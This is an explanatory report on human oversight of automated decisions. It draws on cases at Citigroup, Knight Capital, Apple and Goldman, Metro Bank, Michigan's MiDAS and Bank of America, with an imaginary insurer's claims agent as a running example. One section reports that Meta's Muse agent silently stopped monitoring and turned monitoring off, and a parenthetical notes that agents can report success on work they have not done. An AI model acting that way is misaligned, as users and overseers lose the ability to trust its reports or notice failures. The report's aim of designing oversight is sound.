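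| Control | Result | Value of the order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A field showing the order's value | Showed −58,000,000 because a price feed was down, and the trader accepted it | $444 billion |
| A pop-up with 711 warnings | Hard blocks cancelled 58 of the 349 share orders; the trader overrode all the soft warnings | $196 billion |
| A final confirmation | Showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" | $196 billion |
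| Checks on entry to the trading system | Stopped seven more orders | $189 billion |

Only the first 18 lines of the pop-up were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override the soft warnings without reading the rest. The warning about the order's total value would not have helped much, because it lacked the market data needed to display the figure. The final confirmation did display the total, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. By then the trader had seen the number 58 million where they expected it and had dismissed several hundred warnings.

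The trading system began selling at 08:56. It suspended 242 of the orders while they were executing, but others went ahead. The team that normally watched for such problems was on leave. The desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. The desk called other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team raised the matter by email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

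The trader had discovered the mistake on a separate system that showed the desk's overall risk. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion in one direction but showed $800 million in the other, and the figure was rising quickly. By the time of the cancellation at 09:10, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the incident cost it $48 million. The FCA later fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

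Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, but its London desk didn't have one. According to the FCA, such a block would have cancelled the whole order. The firm added one in London, with a limit of $4 billion, eleven days after the incident.

### Fewer requests

A firm can give reviewers fewer cases and more time for each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and argues that escalating more cases can make a policy less safe, because each extra case makes reviewers more likely to approve without thinking.

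Suppose the insurer's agent makes 100 wrong recommendations in a month. If it escalates 400 claims, including 80 of the errors, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those errors, they prevent 72. If it escalates 1,200 claims, including all 100 errors, and tired reviewers catch only 60 per cent, they prevent 60. The insurer would pay $16,000 more and prevent 12 fewer errors. These catch rates are invented, and the insurer would have to measure its own to know how many claims to escalate.

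Software can also do some of the screening. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers caught six that it had allowed.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the classifier would block. Anthropic also reports on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work could explain part of that gap. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems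 themselves.

At the insurer, automatic checks on receipts and duplicate payments could leave reviewers more time for conflicts that need judgment. Reviewers might also handle similar claims together. One reviewer who saw all eleven claims about hidden pipes would have spotted the form's missing question sooner than several reviewers who each saw one or two.

### Planted test cases

If real errors are rare, a firm can plant fake ones among the cases people review. The evidence that this makes people more attentive is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for improving the detection of rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets, in which people learned whether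 they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

Planted cases are more clearly useful for measuring how well people review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers harmless but materially wrong proposals, and blocking the proposed actions before they take effect. It also suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. If approval is a formality, the agent in effect has more autonomy than the firm's policy states.

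The insurer could plant 50 wrong recommendations a month among its 1,000 real escalations. This would take 12.5 hours of reviewers' time, cost $1,000, and lengthen the average wait from 23.5 to about 31 minutes. If reviewers caught 25 of the 50, the insurer could estimate their catch rate at 50 per cent, give or take 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether the review works, but not to compare one reviewer with another.

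The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a water damage claim in which the invoice subtly contradicts the letter. Obvious errors would make reviewers seem more accurate than they are. But if half the errors reviewers see are planted, they may learn to recognise the test cases and check the rest less carefully.

### Independent second judgments

A second reviewer helps most when the two don't share information or assumptions that could mislead them both. If each independently misses 30 per cent of errors, together they miss 9 per cent. They are likely to miss closer to 30 per cent if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval.

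Reviewers can judge more independently if they decide before seeing the agent's recommendation. The experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their ratings after seeing the AI's. Sticking to a first answer offers some protection against a bad recommendation, but it also means ignoring good ones. Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the file without a proposed answer. Reviewers who decide some claims unaided may, however, keep their skills longer.

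The insurer can't afford to review every claim twice. A second review costs $20 and, at the same miss rate as the first, catches 70 per cent of the remaining errors. If an error would cost $200, the second review is worthwhile only when there is at least a 14 per cent chance that the first review missed one. If an error would cost $20,000, a 0.14 per cent chance is enough. The insurer should therefore save second reviews for its largest payments and give the second reviewer a different source to check, such as the bank's record of pending payments.

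### Hard blocks

A hard block works however tired or trusting the reviewer is, provided the firm sets it at a useful level. Citigroup's London desk had a $2 billion hard block on individual share orders, which the FCA considered too high to be effective. The firm later cut it to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a share when its price had moved by 5 per cent. The firm raised the threshold to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the 2022 incident.

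The insurer could block any payment that exceeds the policy's maximum. This is unlikely to stop many valid claims, and reviewers would no longer need to check for payments above the maximum. Like the $500 limit, though, it would let through incorrect payments of ordinary size.

Firms also have to decide who can remove a block. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but users can switch the mode off or run the command themselves. If the insurer's reviewers could lift a block with one click, they would soon treat it like another soft warning. The insurer could instead require a manager who doesn't handle the claims queue to lift the block and record a reason. That would delay the occasional valid payment, and the insurer would have to keep such a manager available.

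## Failures that raise no effective alarm

A silent failure is an error or stoppage that produces no alert anyone acts on, so the case never reaches a reviewer who could correct it. Sometimes no rule matches the error, as when the insurer's robot pays $280 for a $180 repair. Sometimes the software detects the problem but alerts people who don't consider it their responsibility. A process can also stop without anyone noticing, because an empty list of escalations looks the same whether the agent is working well or has stopped reading claims.

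### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10 per cent of trading in listed American shares. In 2012 it lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The main account is an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router filled customers' orders by sending smaller "child" orders to exchanges until each customer's order was complete. In July 2012, Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code replaced Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. It also reused the order setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

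Power Peg had relied on a counter that stopped the child orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders if anything activated it. When Knight installed the new code in late July, a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

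| Time on 1 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 am | Orders for early trading reach the router, and an internal system starts sending emails that name the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9:30 am | The system has sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff, and nobody has acted on them |
| 9:30 am | The market opens, the eighth server begins sending child orders without stopping, and senior staff see large positions building up in one account |
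| During the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the router stays connected; they remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which activates Power Peg there too |

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router sent more than 4 million orders, according to an SEC press release (2013). That is roughly 1,500 a second. The SEC's legal order mentions "millions" of orders and over 4 million executions, or completed trades. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

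Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review such messages when they arrived. Staff called them "BNET rejects", which suggests a routine record of rejected orders. Apparently no one was responsible for reading them, although they identified the router and came an hour and a half before the losses began.

### What the market access rule required

The SEC adopted the market access rule in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on exchanges. The rule requires controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer over a preset financial limit. The controls must also block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

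Knight had parts of such a system. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. Assuming the positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit in about a second. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, and sent no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when volumes were high, so its figures were wrong that morning.

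Knight did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the SEC had not issued formal guidance on the rule, so brokers had to work out from the order what the SEC expected.

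### Did the emails look like a warning at the time?

The SEC thought a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the losses. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, an essay on the web operations blog Kitchen Soap, objects that this is hindsight. The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with a rule, and its order does not explain why people at Knight acted as they did. It omits who received the emails, why the system used email, and how many similar messages arrived on an ordinary day. The 97 emails might not have stood out to someone who receives thousands.

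Similarly, the essay argues that engineers commonly respond to a failed release by restoring the last version that worked. Knight's staff did this on the seven servers, not knowing that the old version was the dangerous one. The essay also argues that people tend to call a control "reasonably designed" until an accident happens, and inadequate afterwards.

This is a good defence of the staff, and the SEC's claim about the emails is hard to assess without knowing how many unimportant messages arrived with them. The argument is less convincing as a defence of the router's design. Knight had already set a $2 million limit on the account's holdings. Linking the router to that limit would have stopped the orders even if nobody had read an email or remembered Power Peg.

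### Cases that never arrive

Some failures happen between two systems that each appear to work. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card credit card in August 2019. Apple designed the screens on the customer's phone, and Goldman lent the money and investigated disputed charges. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *In the Matter of Apple Inc* (2024), tens of thousands of disputes never reached Goldman.

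A customer who wanted to dispute a charge filled in a short form and sent a prepared message. In June 2020, Apple added a second form for certain types of dispute, with a link under the words "Ok. We'll need a little more information about this transaction." Until at least July 2021, Apple did not forward these disputes if the customer did not complete the second form. Neither company contacted these customers again or told them that nobody would investigate.

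Some customers waited a long time for refunds, and Goldman reported some to credit agencies over the disputed amounts. Goldman saw no dispute to investigate, and Apple saw only an unfinished form. Customers had sent a message and received a reply, so they had reason to think the process was under way.

Forwarding the disputes would not have guaranteed an answer either. According to the CFPB's *In the Matter of Goldman Sachs Bank USA* (2024), Goldman's board was told in a presentation four days before the launch that the disputes system was "not fully ready". Goldman later failed to send about 145,000 dispute-resolution letters on time or at all. Apple paid a $25 million penalty, while Goldman paid $45 million and had to provide at least $19.8 million in redress (Bloomberg Government, *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe*, 2024). These sums also cover claims that the companies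 misled customers about interest-free instalments. Neither company admitted or denied the findings.

Metro Bank, a British lender, automated its monitoring for money laundering in June 2016. Because of an error in the data feed, the monitor did not receive transactions made on the day a customer opened an account, or any later ones until the bank updated the account record. From June 2016 to December 2020, the bank failed to properly monitor over 60 million transactions worth more than £51 billion, according to the Financial Conduct Authority, which fined it £16.7 million.

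Junior staff at Metro raised concerns in 2017 and 2018, but their attempts to escalate the problem failed, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes. The bank identified the error only in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to its core banking records (FCA, 2024). A monitor that reports suspicious transactions gives no sign that it is missing some, and a manager could have taken a low number of reports as good news.

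### An agent that stops watching

Meta released an AI agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. It can send emails, make payments and keep working when the user is away. Reuters saw internal posts by employees who had tested it, and the Reuters report appeared in The Straits Times as *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*.

One employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. The agent stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors, and at times turned off monitoring "for no apparent reason". These details come from one person's post, and Meta did not immediately comment on them. The report gives no indication of how often customers experience these failures.

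A longer version of the report, Republic World's *Meta Launches New AI Agent That Can Access Other Apps*, mentions a second agent that monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it ask for authorisation. That may prevent a bad purchase, but it is no help when Muse stops planning any actions. The user would probably assume that no tickets had come up for sale. (An agent can also report success on work that it has not done, which is a different problem.)

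### Heartbeats and completion checks

A heartbeat is a signal that a process sends at regular intervals while it is working. A separate program raises an alarm when the signal stops. If both run on the same computer, one fault could stop the process and the alarm together.

The signal should depend on the agent completing useful work. Muse's computer may well have kept running after the agent stopped refreshing the page, so a signal that only confirmed the computer was on would not have revealed the problem, but the time of the last successful refresh would have.

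Suppose the imaginary insurer receives 20 claims an hour by day and two an hour at night, at random moments. During the day, an hour without a completed claim would almost never occur by chance, so an alarm after one empty hour would be reliable. At night, about one hour in seven would be empty by chance, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. The insurer could instead submit a test claim every hour, with no real payment, and check that the agent handles it correctly.

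Unlike a heartbeat, which monitors the whole process, a completion check tracks each case. Every claim should reach a final state, such as paid, refused or withdrawn, within a set time, and the engine should list those that don't. The clock has to start when the customer first makes contact. US rules gave Goldman 30 days to acknowledge a billing dispute and at most 90 to resolve it, but Goldman's timers could not start for a dispute that Apple had not sent. If Apple had checked for disputes still unanswered after a week, it would have found the unfinished forms.

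### Reconciling inputs with outputs

Reconciliation compares what went into a process with what came out. At the end of a month, the insurer might find this:

| State of the claims received | Claims |
|---|---|
| Decided by the agent | 8,800 |
| Decided by a reviewer | 1,000 |
| Waiting for a reviewer or the policyholder | 160 |
| No record after arrival | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The 40 claims with no record are silent failures, and no alarm inside the workflow would have revealed them. The insurer has to take the total from the claim form's own records, because the agent's list would leave out any claims that never reached the agent. The insurer should also match individual claim numbers, because the totals would agree if the workflow lost 40 claims and processed 40 others twice.

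Metro Bank did not compare its data store with the monitoring system, according to Penningtons' *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions*. HSBC also failed to check that its monitoring systems were receiving complete data, according to *Metro Bank* by the law firm Hickman & Rose. Metro corrected its feed in July 2019 but did not introduce a consistent check until December 2020, so for 17 months it could not be sure that the fix had worked or that no new gap had opened.

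The SEC suggested that Knight could have used a similar control, comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A simple count would have raised false alarms, because one customer order can legitimately produce several child orders. Comparing the number of shares would have worked better, since a broker has no reason to keep buying after it has filled the order. Power Peg's counter made this comparison until Knight moved it.

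### Owners and automatic stops

An alert needs a named person who has to respond, a deputy, and a deadline after which it goes to someone more senior. Knight's emails went to a group. The person responsible also needs the authority to stop the process, or quick access to someone who has it. Metro's junior staff knew about the problem but evidently could not get it fixed. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

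The owner should also be able to remove useless alerts. Another message in a stream that nobody reads would do little for safety, even though an auditor could later point to it as a warning.

When damage builds up faster than a person can react, the software has to stop by itself. If a fault made the insurer's agent pay the same $180 phone claim once a second, it would pay out $648,000 in an hour. If the engine stopped all payments after 100 in an hour, the loss would be at most $18,000. A limit on the total paid for each claim would stop the second payment.

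After a storm, though, genuine claims could exceed 100 an hour, and policyholders would have to wait until a manager raised the limit. Stopping a process that monitors for danger is itself harmful. If Metro's monitor had shut down on detecting a fault while payments continued, the bank would have failed to monitor even more transactions. A monitor's shutdown should trigger an urgent alarm and hold the riskiest payments until monitoring resumes.

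### How many completed claims to check

None of these controls can tell whether the agent decided a claim correctly. For that, the insurer has to review a random sample of claims. If a share e of decisions is wrong and reviewers check n of them, then:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month with an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that a sample of 100 decisions contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. More than a third of such samples would therefore contain no errors, although the agent would be making 100 wrong decisions a month.

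| Error rate | Chance that 100 claims include an error | Claims needed for a 95% chance | Cost at $20 a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 | $1,180 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 | $5,980 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 | $59,900 |

(The formula assumes a very large pool of claims. With only 10,000, the insurer would need somewhat fewer.)

Checking 299 claims would take about 75 hours, nearly a quarter of the two reviewers' time. It would find about three errors, worth $600, so correcting them wouldn't by itself justify the cost. The sample is worthwhile mainly because an error may have a cause that affects many other claims, and a clean result would be some evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

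The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss 30 per cent of errors, the insurer needs to have 427 claims reviewed for the same 95 per cent chance.

A smaller sample can be enough if the insurer knows which claims are likely to contain errors. Suppose all 100 errors are among the 300 claims with foreign receipts, so a third of those claims are wrong. Checking eight of those claims would give a 96 per cent chance of finding an error. The insurer might choose that group because it had just changed the currency rule, but it would still need the general sample to find faults it had no reason to suspect.

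The sample also has to come from the list of claims received, because a sample of completed decisions cannot include the 40 claims that disappeared. Similarly, an audit of the disputes Goldman resolved would not have found the ones Apple never sent.

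## Fraud decisions without investigators in Michigan and at Bank of America

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system decide that people had committed fraud and start collecting money from them. From September 2020 to June 2021, Bank of America used an automated filter to reject reports of theft from unemployment benefit cards, and for much of that time it also froze the accounts. The failures were visible because many of the people affected complained, and some won, but the software went on making the same mistake in other cases.

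### Why Michigan automated

After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3 per cent, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state's auditor also found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years. The agency responded with a $47 million system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

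CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency on fraud detection, urged it to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. But it also suggested that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, which an examiner would then review. Under that plan, an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been easier. The agency instead let the system issue fraud findings without an examiner.

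### From a discrepancy to a fraud finding

The fullest account of how MiDAS worked is the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in December 2020. It summarises pretrial evidence from a lawsuit against two contractors and several officials.

MiDAS compared the wages employers had reported with the benefits claimants had received. If the two seemed to conflict, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer if she had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if she had chosen paper. If she didn't answer, the system recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. Some answers led to the same finding, even when she indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. The software followed "logic trees", branching rules the agency had written, and could not determine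 what a claimant intended.

MiDAS usually made these findings at night. It then sent notices demanding the overpayment plus a penalty of twice that sum, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment and then intercepted her tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished her wages.

The agency charged one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, $9,355 in overpayments and $22,702 in penalties, plus interest, and collected $5,983.71 of it. She acknowledged reporting her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. She said she never received the questionnaires because she had moved. Several later letters came back as undeliverable, and the court noted that the agency did nothing to check whether she knew about the findings.

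The questionnaire did not warn people that not responding would count as fraud. MiDAS also reviewed claims from the previous six years, so it sent questions to people who had stopped receiving benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. According to allegations the district court summarised in an earlier ruling, the system sometimes did not send the questionnaire at all.

Silence is weak evidence of fraud if honest people often don't see the question. Suppose the imaginary insurer flags 1,000 claims, of which 100 are dishonest, and asks each policyholder to explain. If 90 of the dishonest policyholders and 450 of the honest ones don't reply, a rule that treats silence as fraud produces 540 findings of fraud, and 83 per cent of them are wrong. Phoning all 540 would take 135 hours and cost $10,800, while the 450 errors would cost $90,000 at $200 each.

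### Averaged wages and missing records

Unemployment benefits depend on what a person earned each week, but employers often reported wages for a whole quarter. CSG had recommended averaging the quarterly wages across the weeks when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

For example, someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims $300 a week for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she seems to have concealed earnings in every week she claimed. If the agency treated all $2,400 of her benefits as overpaid and added a penalty of four times that amount, she would owe $12,000.

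The agency's records for another claimant, Khadija Cole, showed wages of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, which suggests averaging. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay $18,824 in penalties, but Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy.

MiDAS could also be missing records. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a 2017 investigation by the Detroit Free Press, found signs that the agency had failed to import some data from its 30-year-old mainframe and had lost or corrupted other data. In April 2014 a judge threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had correctly reported that he had quit his job. The finding would have been very unlikely if MiDAS had had access to that report.

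Newer documents could also be missing from MiDAS. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a scanning system that MiDAS could not read. In January 2015, a judge reversed the fraud finding against him.

Officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with importing data. The investigation relies largely on individual appeals, so it can't show how many of the errors came from missing records. The rules on silence and averaged wages could produce false findings even when every record was present.

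### What the reviews counted

In December 2016 the agency announced that it had reviewed 22,427 fraud findings and overturned 93 per cent of them, as FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports. It upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965, according to the Associated Press (2017). The computer had decided these cases alone. The agency conducted the review with the US Department of Labor (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017)), at the request of Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman. The high rate is more credible because an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own errors.

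The state auditor had published a similar figure that February, but it covered only fraud findings that were appealed. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld 8 per cent of these findings and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92 per cent.

Some of the 92 per cent may have been correct, because a judge can send a case back for the agency to reconsider. People with a good defence are also probably more likely to appeal. Even in cases that did not involve fraud, judges upheld only 21 per cent of the agency's decisions.

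The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed the remaining cases. It reported the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) and interim results for cases with staff involvement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

| Group of fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
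|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (December 2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, interim result (May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final result (August 2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final result (August 2017) | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases in the final result | 62,784 | 70% |

The final result almost certainly includes the first group, because the agency said it covered all cases from the period that people had not appealed, and in May the agency had counted the 2016 cases as part of the same review. If all 22,427 cases are among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the other 17,768. The 85 per cent figure is therefore a better estimate for the computer's decisions over the whole period than the more widely quoted 93 per cent. The agency did not explain why its count of computer-only cases had nearly doubled.

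The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Those claimants might still owe the overpayment, but not the penalty. After the first review, the agency owed refunds to only 2,571 people, partly because in many cases it had not yet collected anything.

### Whether a person's involvement was enough

The agency reversed 44 per cent of the findings in cases that had gone to an investigator, about half the rate for findings the computer made alone. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the investigators may not account for the whole difference. Investigators still did not prevent a large number of bad findings.

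Much of the problem lay in the rules that staff applied. In the interim results, 72 per cent of reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, a practice that the Department of Labor later disallowed. All the other reasons together led to reversals in only about 13 per cent of the cases reviewed. (The agency reversed the averaged cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which was often difficult to obtain, so some of these claimants may really have been overpaid.)

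Staff used the same logic trees as the computer. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside every step but one. The agency sent a questionnaire to an old address, and one of its notices came back as undeliverable. She later phoned to update her address, but nobody resent the questionnaire. The agency then issued another fraud finding, which she overturned on appeal in 2017.

In other cases, the employee did only clerical work. An employee typed in handwritten questionnaire answers that Hyon Pak had given two years earlier and opened the fraud cases. About four hours later, the software closed them and issued the findings. A log that showed only whether an employee had worked on the file would record this as human involvement.

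Contact with the claimant was more useful. In 15 per cent of the interim reversals, the agency reached the claimant and got new information. An investigator who asks what happened can learn things that aren't in the file, as the insurer's reviewer did when she phoned the plumber about the floor.

### Appeals as feedback

An appeal lets someone with a strong reason to find a mistake point it out to the firm or agency. A Michigan claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to a judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. In the 2023 ruling *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, published by FindLaw, federal appeal judges relied partly on these stages when they granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors. They noted that the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs notices well before it took any money. They left open whether the forms were constitutional.

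Appeals were hard to use. According to the district court, many people learned of a finding only after the appeal deadline, and the notices omitted that late appeals were possible for good cause. Michigan Public (2015) described a man named Patterson who paid a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes. The judge found no evidence of fraud. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge.

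Only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, about one in fourteen, were resolved through appeals, compared with 62,784 in which people did not appeal. A manager who counts only successful appeals can mistake a faulty process for an accurate one.

Of the insurer's 540 findings, 450 (83 per cent) were wrong. Suppose one in fourteen of the wrongly accused policyholders appeals, and all of them win. The manager sees 32 successful appeals and may conclude that the other 94 per cent of findings were sound. The share of appeals that succeed, here 100 per cent, is a better warning.

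A few appeals are also enough to reveal a serious problem. If half of all contested findings were sound, the chance that judges would uphold at most one of the first ten would be about 1 per cent. Such a result would justify pausing the rule and checking a random sample of uncontested findings.

Michigan's judges identified the cause of the error in some cases. In July 2014, one wrote that MiDAS had wrongly accused a claimant because it could not read fact-finding information. But a judge could correct only the case at hand, and the agency kept issuing automated findings for another year. After a successful appeal, somebody has to trace the cause and change the rule, as with exceptions, and also look for earlier cases with the same fault.

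### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Bank of America issued prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 states. When a cardholder reported a transaction she had not made, US law required the bank to investigate. Until late September 2020, its staff might compare the transaction's location with her home and habits, look at cash machine footage, or contact her, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

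These reports surged in the summer of 2020. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that it would need to review specific accounts in detail to decide whether there was fraud, but said the volume made this "unmanageable". The bank had a real capacity problem, because millions of people had lost their jobs and criminals were also exploiting the benefit programmes.

On 28 September Bank of America introduced a filter with three indicators. If a fraud report met any of them, the bank automatically decided that no unauthorised transaction had taken place and normally froze the account. Cardholders with frozen accounts could not withdraw their benefits or receive new ones. Some fell behind on bills, and some faced eviction or foreclosure.

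The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 reports from California that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back. Software can easily reopen old cases, as MiDAS did with claims from years before, but it is no easier for people to find old evidence or realise that the decision has changed.

According to the order, about 188,000 reports came from people whom the filter had wrongly refused. It doesn't give the total number of reports the filter rejected or how many of those were fraudulent, so nobody can calculate an error rate to compare with Michigan's.

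### How cardholders could contest the decision

In California, the bank's refusal letters did not mention that it had frozen the account. Some cardholders received a separate letter days later, and others received none. Those who phoned could spend hours on hold, and some phone agents wrongly told them that the state had ordered the freeze.

Until March 2021, the bank generally told these cardholders to confirm their identity with California's Employment Development Department. This resembled an escalation, but the department could not handle the calls. In July 2020 it had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it was answering and resolving only 1 per cent of calls. The bank was in frequent contact with the department but did not tell it about the filter before introducing it.

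The one exception was that a cardholder in particular hardship could regain access if a complaint through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media reached the bank's executives. This helped some people who had assistance or contacts, but the executives would have learned little about everyone else.

From 18 March 2021, the bank blocked cards instead of freezing accounts and let cardholders prove their identity directly to the bank. This handled large volumes better, since an honest cardholder could regain access without waiting for a full investigation. But the filter still automatically refused her original report until 8 June 2021.

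### The two processes compared

| Step | Michigan | Bank of America |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the decision | An apparent conflict between wages and benefits, followed by silence or certain answers | A cardholder's report of theft that met any of three indicators |
| Who had to prove the case | The claimant had to answer in 10 or 14 days, then overturn a finding of intent | The cardholder had to challenge a refusal and, if the account was frozen, prove her identity |
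| Consequence | Repayment, penalties, and loss of tax refunds or wages | Loss of the disputed money and usually access to all benefits on the card |
| How to contest an error | Protest within 30 days, then appeal to a judge | Ask the bank to reconsider; in California, also go through the state to unfreeze the account |

Both organisations stopped collecting the evidence that would have distinguished fraud from honest mistakes or theft, and left the person affected to provide it. This burden was especially perverse at Bank of America because reporting a theft could get a cardholder's account frozen. Some customers will stop reporting errors if they risk losing access to their money by doing so.

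### What forced the change

The Michigan agency made the first change itself. Its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, testified that she switched off the automated findings around August 2015 because staff had warned her that the system found fraud too often, according to the same court's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, said he had advised against the fraud logic trees earlier, but that his advice "went unheeded".

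The following month, a Department of Labor official told the agency that an automated system could not make fraud findings. Moffet-Massey replied that staff had found no such limit in the regulations. In November the department formally found that the practice broke federal rules.

The system's decisions stayed in effect after it was switched off. The agency was still taking money from Mendyk in July 2016, almost a year later. In January 2017, a federal judge approved an agreement to halt collection on the old findings until staff had reviewed each one, the Associated Press reported. The agency later refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. In 2024, a state court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people.

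Bank of America stopped using the filter 13 months before the regulators issued their orders in July 2022, and the CFPB's order does not explain why. As in Michigan, the earlier decisions stayed in effect. Until at least December 2021, the bank returned the money it had taken back in the 11,000 reopened cases only if the cardholder asked it to reconsider.

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million and ordered it to set up a committee to oversee the cards, according to Reg Report's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed* (2022). A spokesperson for the bank said the states were responsible for the programmes (PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing*).

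The bank also had to repay the disputed sums it had wrongly refused, add a lump sum for the harm people suffered from losing access, and let them claim more through an independent administrator. The CFPB expected this to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a press release that ABI, a bankruptcy association, reposted.

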